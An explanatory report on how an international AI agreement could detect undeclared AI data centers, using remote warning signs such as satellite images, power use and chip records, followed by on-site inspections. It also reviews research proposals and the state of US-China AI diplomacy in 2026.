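# On-site inspection of suspected AI facilities after remote warning signs

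## What is a two-stage inspection system, and why would an AI agreement need one?

A two-stage inspection system is a method for finding hidden treaty violations. In the first stage, a state or an international body monitors many sites from a distance and picks out the few that look suspicious. In the second, it sends people to inspect those few. Nuclear arms control already combines remote monitoring with inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, routinely uses satellite images to evaluate states' reports and plan its inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

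An AI agreement, a hypothetical treaty between states to limit or regulate large-scale AI development, would face a similar problem. Such development takes thousands of specialized chips running for months in data centers. A state that cut back would want to know that its rivals had done the same, but a rival could cheat simply by not reporting a data center.

### From a flag to a finding

In a hypothetical case, states A and B have signed an AI agreement that requires each to report every site above a certain computing capacity. They measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. A's satellites photograph a new windowless building in an industrial district of B. Cooling units cover the roof, a heavy power line runs to the fence, and B has reported no site at that address. Each observation is a flag, meaning a remote or indirect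 sign that makes a site suspicious without proving a violation. The building is an undeclared facility if it holds enough AI chips to fall under the agreement, but it could also be a cold-storage warehouse, a cryptocurrency mine or a data center full of ordinary servers.

A's easiest next step is to ask B for clarification, which takes only a diplomatic note. B may settle the matter at once with electricity records, a building permit or an invitation to visit, or it may send a reply that explains nothing. The drawback of asking is that B learns which building A has noticed.

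Someone must then decide whether the remaining suspicion justifies a visit. The inspection threshold is the probability of a violation above which sending inspectors is worth its cost. Suppose the case clears it. A becomes the requesting state, B the inspected state, and the visit is an on-site inspection, in which inspectors have a right of physical access. Because A suspects this particular site, the visit is also a challenge inspection, a kind that usually comes at short notice so that B has little time to clear the building. (The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to challenge inspections, and none has ever requested one.)

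Even if B is innocent, it will have things in the building that it does not want A to see. A lawful data center may hold a company's unreleased models, its customers' data or military work. Inspections therefore need managed access, a set of rules that let the inspected state protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. For instance, B might cover the screens and lock away the documents but let the inspectors look at enough of the hardware to tell what kind of chips are in the racks.

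The visit can end in several ways. The inspectors may find the AI chips. They may find freezers and report a clean finding, which means they found no evidence of a violation. That doesn't prove that none exists, since B may have trucked the chips away the night before. They may leave unsure. Or B may refuse to let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation in its own right, and that the parties could presume it points to a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without some such rule, B could block the second stage whenever the first stage had been right.

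### Why neither stage is enough

Remote signs are attractive because A can collect them without anyone's permission. Besides satellite images, Wasil and colleagues list power consumption, customs records, large financial transactions and tips from insiders. Each has a known workaround. A state can put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, buy hardware through shell companies, or make its own chips. Measurements of power use may also be too coarse to catch anything but large violations. In addition, a facility that complies with the agreement can look like one that violates it.

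Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that B has 1,000 buildings that could house a large number of AI chips, and that five of them are undeclared AI facilities. The base rate, the share of all candidate sites that are undeclared AI facilities, is then five in a thousand. A flags four of the five, so its detection rate, the probability that a real violation is flagged (or, in the second stage, found by an inspection), is four in five. The fifth facility is a missed violation. A also flags 40 of the 995 innocent buildings, and these are false alarms. If A picked one of the 44 flagged buildings at random and publicly accused B over it, A would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

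Inspectors could sort that list, but they needed the flags to produce it. Without flags, A would have to search up to a thousand buildings almost blindly to find five. A rival would not accept a thousand visits, and even forty-four are a lot to ask. Inspections take people, money and time. Wasil and colleagues name intrusion as a particular problem, since governments may see foreign inspectors as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, and how much intrusion a government accepts will depend on how tense its relations with other countries are and how much it fears advanced AI.

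The division of labor has a weakness, though. A visit can correct a false alarm, but inspectors never visit the fifth facility because the first stage missed it. Wasil and colleagues hope that imperfect methods will combine like slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others. Flags can combine this way if one flag is enough to put a site on the list. For example, customs records may reveal a facility that satellite images miss. But inspections cannot cover the holes in the flags. To expose a hidden facility, A has to flag it and then also recognize it on the spot, so adding the second stage can only lower the share of violations that A finds. In return, A can be far more confident about the sites that remain on its list. A could loosen its flags until they caught all five facilities, but it would then have to send inspectors to many more innocent buildings.

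### Declared and undeclared computing

Most inspections under an AI agreement would probably be routine, unlike the case above. Routine inspections check whether a state has reported accurately on the sites it declared. They can follow a regular schedule, and they imply no accusation. A challenge inspection starts from one party's suspicion. It may target a declared site where A suspects forbidden activity, but a building that B never declared is harder to inspect because the inspectors must first establish that it contains an AI facility at all.

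Baker and colleagues use the same distinction to split verification into two goals. For declared computing, the verifier must check that models and their outputs were produced in the way the state claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, it must check that known data centers have no unaccounted use, and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Two-stage inspection mainly serves this last check. It suits hidden data centers much better than scattered chips, since a few racks in each of a hundred office basements would show very little in satellite images.

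The idea entered AI policy piecemeal. Wasil and colleagues published an early list of ten verification methods, divided into three groups by whose consent they require. The first group, national technical means, requires no one's consent. In arms control, the term usually refers to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors used to check compliance, but Wasil and colleagues also include insiders, customs data and financial intelligence. The second group depends on access and consists of inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The third depends on hardware, such as chips that report their own location or unauthorized use. The list includes both halves of a two-stage system, but largely as separate entries, each with its own precedents and evasion techniques. Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart published longer treatments in 2025.

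Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements to six "layers" of verification, each of which they think could be sufficient on its own if fully built. Three layers are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. If that ranking is right, the first warning would typically come from an insider, and satellite images would corroborate it. But they also call the effectiveness of all three personnel layers "unclear". Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. The ranking is an informed judgment rather than a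 measured result, based on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis, and it comes from a working paper without formal peer review.

### Where politics stood in late 2026

No AI agreement in force appears to give one state's inspectors the right to enter another state's data centers. Some proposals would, including the Uppsala proposal and a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The measures governments agreed on during 2026 were much more limited.

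The United States and China took the most concrete step at a summit in Washington in late September. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel would carry what each government chooses to report. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

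Chinese sources also did not list inspections among the topics they expected in the next round of talks. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue in November will discuss"), the state-media-linked account Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天) named three subjects: a common classification of risks, the rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international setting for the talks. The second included what should happen if a side failed to report, which was the closest the agenda came to verification.

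President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was set for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the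 foreseeable future".

Other governments have asked for more. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 political leaders urged UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The call does not mention inspections and, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, is not binding. Neither the United States nor China was among the 22 signatories. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, complained that the two powers had built a private channel which "does nothing to verify".

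David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, went further and said that nobody could check whether China was keeping any AI commitment. In Fox News remarks quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union: "In this case, we don’t have trust and we can’t verify."

Sacks may well be right about some commitments for now. Checking a promise about what happens inside the chips, for example that a model passed certain tests before release, would depend on technical tools that Baker and colleagues themselves expect a determined state to circumvent until much more research is done. A promise not to hide large data centers is different because a data center is a physical object that draws a great deal of power, gives off heat and employs people who know what it is. Whether outsiders could find one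 is an empirical question, and Sacks offers no evidence on it in the quoted remarks.

A stronger version of his objection is that inspectors get in only if an agreement lets them in, and a government that expects to be cheated will not sign one. Baker and colleagues agree that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. The first stage partly addresses this problem, because a state can study satellite images, power use and chip shipments without a treaty. The United States or China could test now how well its warning signs identify large data centers whose locations it already knows, and how often they point to something else.

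## Which remote signs could mark a building as a suspected AI facility?

Epoch AI, a research institute outside government that tracks trends in AI, has already tried something close to that test to find and measure large AI data centers, using mostly public sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that its analysts look for in satellite images. Cooling units, which look like rectangles with fans on top, surround the building or cover its roof. Backup diesel generators stand in a row beside it. A substation, which connects the site to the electrical grid, usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it, though in China a plain rectangular building often covers it. The analysts rely on the combination because a factory can also have a substation or rooftop fans.

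Even together, the three features only point to a data center, which may have nothing to do with AI. Servers that store bank records or stream films also need cooling and backup power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. They also expect some trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

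### Two announced sites seen from above

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst compared public claims about two very large data centers with satellite images of the sites. The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced it in October 2024 with a planned electrical capacity of 100 megawatts (MW). A free, low-resolution satellite image from the day before the announcement confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows bare ground where part of the foundation should be. The steel framework was only nearing completion around August. The analyst concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also pushed back its schedule, from operation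 by the third quarter of 2025 to a first phase due in December 2026.

The second site is Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. The photographs came from a specially commissioned flight rather than a satellite. The analyst argues that satellites could have counted the turbines too, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that xAI was by then allowed to keep.

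In both cases the analyst knew where to look and had a specific claim to check. Finding an unknown site is much harder. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. The site could have become almost anything. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, it is doubtful that images alone can reveal even the largest data centers to someone who does not already know where they are.

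Similarly, Epoch AI's analysts usually start from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, and then turn to images. For example, they found several Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had built there, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when a search for a Meta data center turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. But a state that hides a data center will not announce it. A government with its own satellites could search far more ground than researchers who pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a recent image, though it would still have to sort through the look-alikes.

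Thermal images, which measure the heat coming off a building, might help with that. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center would stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for concealed sites. But other businesses that run day and night, such as smelters and paper mills, would also give off steady heat. So far, the case for thermal images rests more on physics than on trials. The Federation of American Scientists study leaves them to future research, while noting that a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That is probably enough to tell one large building from the next, but not to detect a few racks of chips inside a bigger building.

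### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones.

The claim comes from a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every facility below. But only four facilities were below 10 MW, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample has nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, or higher if the smallest site the classifier recognized was well above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the size of that site or the number of sites above 10 MW.

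They also give no false alarm rate, a serious omission because a classifier that labeled every large building a data center would also recognize all the real ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or a more determined search might find smaller sites.

Their physical argument is better. As a site shrinks, both its cooling equipment and its electricity use come to resemble those of ordinary businesses:

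| Computing capacity | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Where similar equipment is common | Who else has a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly much larger buildings | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Large hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telecom offices |
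| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings | Millions of US businesses |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small need a cooling tower. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of large cooling towers beside a small building would therefore stand out.

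This works only if the site has visible cooling equipment, and some large sites do not. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely. Analysts can also misidentify equipment they can see. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

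The 10 MW limit also seems inconsistent with the other two sources. The Federation of American Scientists study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. Epoch AI warns that it could miss many data centers below 100 MW. The difference is partly because the classifier had to recognize a data center, whereas Epoch AI has to find one first, as an AI agreement would require. On the public evidence, 10 MW is a plausible limit for recognizing a site that someone has already pointed out. For finding one unaided, 50 to 100 MW is a safer guess, though governments may do better than the public evidence suggests.

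An AI agreement would probably limit computing capacity, but the signs outside a building depend on electrical power, and the conversion between the two varies with the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses up to 170 MW for its computing equipment. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts Colossus 2, another xAI site in Memphis, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold almost 12,000. As chips become more efficient, a site too small for satellites to find will hold more computing capacity.

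### Electricity records

Someone with access to a utility's records could look for customers whose consumption is high and nearly constant. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers do not use much less power at night. Their load still varies somewhat, and Epoch AI puts average use at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

The list of such customers above 10 MW is long but manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines are an especially close match because they are also buildings full of chips running around the clock, and electricity use doesn't show what the chips are computing. The US government has identified 137 US mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

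The other difficulty is getting access to energy data. Wasil and colleagues group energy monitoring with the methods that need no consent from the monitored state, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that utility records require the utility's cooperation. A foreign government would have to obtain them secretly or infer power use from the substations and cooling equipment it can photograph. A site with its own power plant may not appear in the utility's records.

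### Chip records and other paper trails

Chip records can also suggest that a country has a hidden facility. If the country has bought a million AI chips and its declared data centers hold 700,000, the other 300,000 are unaccounted for. They may be in a hidden facility, but they may also be in a warehouse, in servers awaiting assembly or in the offices of small companies that nobody counted. In principle, this method works for facilities of any size because it counts chips wherever they are. But unlike the earlier signs, it doesn't identify a building to inspect.

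Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much such accounting can cover. They say Epoch AI identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's own pages support weaker versions of both claims.

The 15% is a share of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, not of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives it for 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 12% of 20.2 million. The 20.2 million are also probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total. This matters when counting hardware because one of Google's newer chips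 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The share is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity across 86 sites. The estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30 to 79%. The original 15% therefore largely reflected how many sites Epoch AI had studied by then. But the newer figure is not a detection rate for hidden facilities either, because the owners of most of these sites announced them, applied for permits or talked to the press.

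"Traced" is too strong a word for the 15.7 million, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts with the chip makers' total sales and divides them among buyers, using the chip makers' financial statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11% to about 13%, for example, partly because Meta's spending had grown so quickly. This is a reasonable way to estimate who owns most of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of capacity at the end of 2025 to five US companies. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the data cover only ownership, and the location of the chips is outside the project's scope.

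That undermines a further step in Koopmanschap and Barten's argument. They reason that much of the remaining 4.5 million chips could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building, and an owner might well help its government hide one. Of the 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed only as belonging to Chinese customers, with no breakdown by company. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals. It cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough to fill several sites at Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit.

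An AI agreement could improve on this by tracking each new chip from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because few companies can make the chips and their components. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the specialized memory. Tracking would not cover chips that a state had already hidden when the agreement began.

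Other records, such as customs records, lead to buildings more directly. Baker and colleagues add the records of data center suppliers, since a data center needs many specialized components besides AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also proposes monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and run a data center. However, ordinary data centers buy much of the same equipment, and a small site may need little beyond standard air conditioning.

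Where permits exist, they can be very precise. Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity of a Google site in Omaha at 210.5 MW from the size and number of its cooling towers, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, which often lists the number of generators and the power of each. But whether permits are published varies by local government, and even more by country. They are most useful for checking states that publish them anyway, because a government running a secret site could withhold its permits.

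### Insiders and intelligence agencies

An insider can report what no camera outside the building can see, including what the chips are for. A smaller facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so fewer people could reveal it. An honest tip can also be wrong. An electrician may have seen racks of servers and assumed that they held AI chips, or a former employee may describe a project that has since moved. Some informants will also be motivated by a grudge or a reward.

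Intelligence agencies can combine all of these sources with their own methods. They could monitor a site's network traffic, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from this. The distinctive traffic of AI training passes between chips inside the building, while the traffic that leaves it is modest and intermittent. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country. They may be most useful at underground sites, which cameras cannot see, and Scher and Thiergart note that states already use such techniques to detect underground construction. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a facility intelligence agencies can find with all their sources and methods.

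### How the signs add up

None of these signs is strong enough alone, so the value of a second sign matters a great deal. The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it at an AI facility divided by the probability of seeing it at an innocent building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of AI facilities give off steady heat and so do 10% of innocent buildings on the list. The likelihood ratio is 8. Suppose also that customs records connect 50% of AI facilities to a shipment of AI chips, against 5% of innocent buildings, for a ratio of 10. If the two signs are independent, meaning that among buildings of the same kind one sign makes the other no more likely, the ratios multiply and the pair is worth 80. (How suspicious the building then is also depends on the base rate.)

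Now replace the customs records with electricity records. Taken alone, a steady load might also have a ratio of 8, and multiplying would give 64. But nearly all the electricity that a building full of chips uses ends up as heat, so the second sign has to be judged among buildings that already show the first. Writing F for an AI facility and I for an innocent building:

$$\frac{P(\text{heat, load}\mid F)}{P(\text{heat, load}\mid I)}=\frac{P(\text{heat}\mid F)}{P(\text{heat}\mid I)}\times\frac{P(\text{load}\mid F,\text{heat})}{P(\text{load}\mid I,\text{heat})}$$

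If 95% of the AI facilities with steady heat also have a steady load, and so do 90% of the innocent buildings with steady heat, the last factor is only about 1.06. The two signs together then have a likelihood ratio of about 8.4, hardly more than heat alone, because innocent buildings with steady heat, such as cryptocurrency mines, usually have a steady load too.

Koopmanschap and Barten call visual detection and power monitoring independent, which is only partly right. Using both can catch facilities that one would miss, since a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw a suspicious amount of power. But when a site shows both signs, the second adds less evidence than an independent sign would, because the fans on the roof are there to remove the heat that the electricity produces. Appearance still adds something to power data, since a smelter also has a steady load but looks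 nothing like a data center. Chip records or an insider's report would usually add more, since they bear on what is inside the building.

Separate documents can also come from the same source. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip holdings from the capacity of xAI's data centers, which it works out partly from satellite images. A match between that estimate and xAI's buildings would therefore prove very little. Intelligence agencies face the same problem when two reports come from one informant.

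Baker and colleagues reasonably class satellite images and open sources as supplements, not as a layer that could suffice alone. They warn that these methods would struggle with a data center that is underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded. Even if a site were in plain view, the verifier would have to guess about the chips inside. Baker and colleagues expect images and open sources to help most "in combination with inspections of suspect sites", which let inspectors look at the racks.

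## What could inspectors establish once inside?

Suppose that B lets A's inspectors into the windowless building with cooling units on its roof. The inspectors want to know whether it is a data center, whether it holds more undeclared AI chips than the agreement allows, and perhaps what those chips have been computing. The questions get harder in that order. A technician could probably answer the first within an hour, but there may not yet be a reliable way to answer the last if B is determined to lie.

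The inspectors may not need all three answers. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement only caps how much computing capacity a state owns, nobody has to check how the state uses it. If B has to report every site above a certain capacity, an unreported one is a violation even if its chips have only run weather simulations. How the chips were used matters if the agreement bans particular activities, such as very large training runs, or if A wants to know how much B gained by cheating.

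### Is it a data center?

Inspectors inside the building can see the server racks, cooling pipes, backup batteries and network cables, which make it hard to mistake the site for a cold store or a paper mill. Cryptocurrency mines, which look the most similar from outside, are also easier to recognize from inside. A typical Bitcoin mining machine contains chips built for a single kind of calculation and doesn't need a fast connection to neighboring machines.

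The power and cooling equipment also limits how many chips the building could run. If each H100-equivalent takes about 1 kilowatt (kW), a building with a 2 MW electrical supply can run roughly 2,000 at once, even if B has hidden more there. With a treaty limit of 10,000, the inspectors could rule out a violation without opening any servers, as long as they allowed for newer chips that do more computation per kilowatt.

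*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines how the United States could check that exported AI chips stay with their approved buyers. It applies similar reasoning in the opposite direction, to infer that chips are absent. If a company supposedly keeps a very large number of chips at a site that could not house them, the chips are probably somewhere else.

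### How many AI chips does it hold?

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting AI chips immediately, since the method needs access but no new technology. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection of exported chips could work. The company first submits a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping records. On site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list, look through the site's equipment database and take photographs stamped with the time and location. They then report any discrepancies.

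At an undeclared facility, the inspectors have no list to start from. B will claim that the racks hold ordinary servers, so the inspectors have to open some of them. If the building has N racks, K of which contain AI chips, and the inspectors open n racks at random, the chance that they miss all the AI chips is

$$P(\text{miss})=\binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Suppose the building has 200 racks and the inspectors open 20 at random. If 40 racks contain AI chips, the chance of missing them all is below 1%. If only four do, it is about 65%. Random checks are therefore likely to detect AI chips spread across many racks, but can easily miss them in a few. These figures also assume that the inspectors can choose from every rack in the building, and the inspected party could put its AI chips in a room that the inspectors don't know about.

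Inspectors could detect such a room by comparing the data center's actual power draw with what its known chips should use, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Suppose they count 3,000 H100s, which should draw about 3 MW, but the building draws a steady 7 MW. The unexplained 4 MW could be powering another 4,000 H100s. But a 10% error in the estimate for the known chips could hide 300 more, and the error grows if the site mixes old and new models. B could also switch off the hidden chips for the day, so the inspectors would need past electricity bills as well as the current meter reading.

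Serial numbers are weak evidence on their own. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they staged thousands of nonworking replicas at the sites where a Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing the real servers. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing dummies by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. The manufacturer's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025.

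A US Commerce Department inspection followed. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, the contractor helped stage dummies in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. He has since pleaded guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the company's co-founder pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant is still a fugitive. The Department of Justice describes the staging only as an attempt, so it is unclear whether the dummies fooled the inspectors. A warehouse full of boxes is also much easier to fake than a running data center.

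Reading the serial numbers from software may not help either. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, relaying reporting by The Information and Reuters, describes smugglers who changed the numbers in the servers' operating systems. Five people involved in smuggling claimed to have evaded recent inspections by Super Micro, though smugglers who were caught would have been less likely to talk to reporters.

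Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming the result with cryptographic attestation. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspectors send a chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its key could have produced. A dummy or an unpowered chip cannot do this. The method fails if B has extracted the key.

But attestation and serial numbers work best against a different kind of cheating. The smugglers wanted missing chips to look present, whereas B wants to hide the chips in its undeclared building. Attestation can prove that a particular chip is in front of the inspectors, but not that there are no others, and B would hardly switch on a chip it was trying to hide.

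Still, B could combine the two kinds of cheating by filling a declared data center with dummy chips and running the real ones at a hidden site. Careful counting at the declared site would then reveal a shortage of real chips. Avellar and Grunewald also propose an easier test, which is to ask the owner to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more would not be a great burden.

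### What have the chips been computing?

The best physical clue to AI training is the network. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, so fast links between thousands of chips suggest that someone at least planned to train on them. But the same equipment can answer users' questions with an existing model or run scientific simulations.

An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating the network. Scher and Thiergart favor limits on interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The outside connection can carry text to users but is too slow for training a model efficiently with chips elsewhere. Inspectors could check the setup without reading any code, though they would have to keep monitoring it. MIRI's draft treaty,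 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes similar restrictions.

Inspectors would depend on records and witnesses to establish past activity. A data center's logs can list which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips, but B's staff control the logs. Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier rerun random segments of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether the results match. The verifier would also have to check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. If the chips could have finished a month's declared work in two weeks, they may have run something else for the other two.

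Both checks have gaps. A state might be able to fabricate records that pass the rerun, and sensors outside a chip can only roughly estimate how much it has computed. More importantly for two-stage inspection, both checks require declarations and measurements that build up over time, and a building that B never declared will have neither when the inspectors first arrive.

Recognizing a training run from its power use would also be difficult against a well-resourced state, Scher and Thiergart expect. It might become feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn how each kind of work affects power use. If B claims that the chips ran something other than AI, Baker and colleagues suggest examining the code or the way data moved between chips, which again requires access to information B may want to keep secret.

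*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations if they adopted the rules today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. It proposes installing special verification hardware in data centers and building a shared data center that both sides have checked. This would help at sites that the inspected state has declared and equipped, but much less at hidden ones.

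*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) argues that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or develop cyberweapons. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than check whether a substance is present.

The contrast holds for what the chips compute, but counting them is closer to chemical analysis, since a technician can identify an H100 without knowing its intended use. Chemical inspectors also face ambiguous materials. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies have also used it as a weapon.

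Baker and colleagues list people who would know about an undeclared facility, including its builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants. Most of them could tell inspectors that the building holds AI servers, but only the researchers and a few officials would know what B trained there. Inspectors could interview people separately and look for contradictions. To protect those who talk, Baker and colleagues suggest private meetings of equal length in a building the verifier controls, so that nobody stands out.

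Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure. The more cautious view seems right for a surprise visit to a secret site, because B will have chosen its staff with secrecy in mind, and they would only have to keep their stories consistent for a short time.

### What remains after a clean-up?

AI inspectors could not use environmental sampling as nuclear inspectors do, because AI chips leave no residue comparable to uranium particles or toxic chemicals. Uranium particles can survive a thorough cleaning and appear in IAEA samples, as at Turquzabad in Iran and Dair Alzour in Syria. Toxic chemicals and their breakdown products can also persist in soil or concrete.

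Removing transformers, chillers and heavy cables could take weeks, and satellites might detect the work. Even a late visit could therefore show that B had equipped the building as a data center. Empty racks and far more cooling than the remaining servers need would be suspicious, but inspectors could not tell from them which chips had been there.

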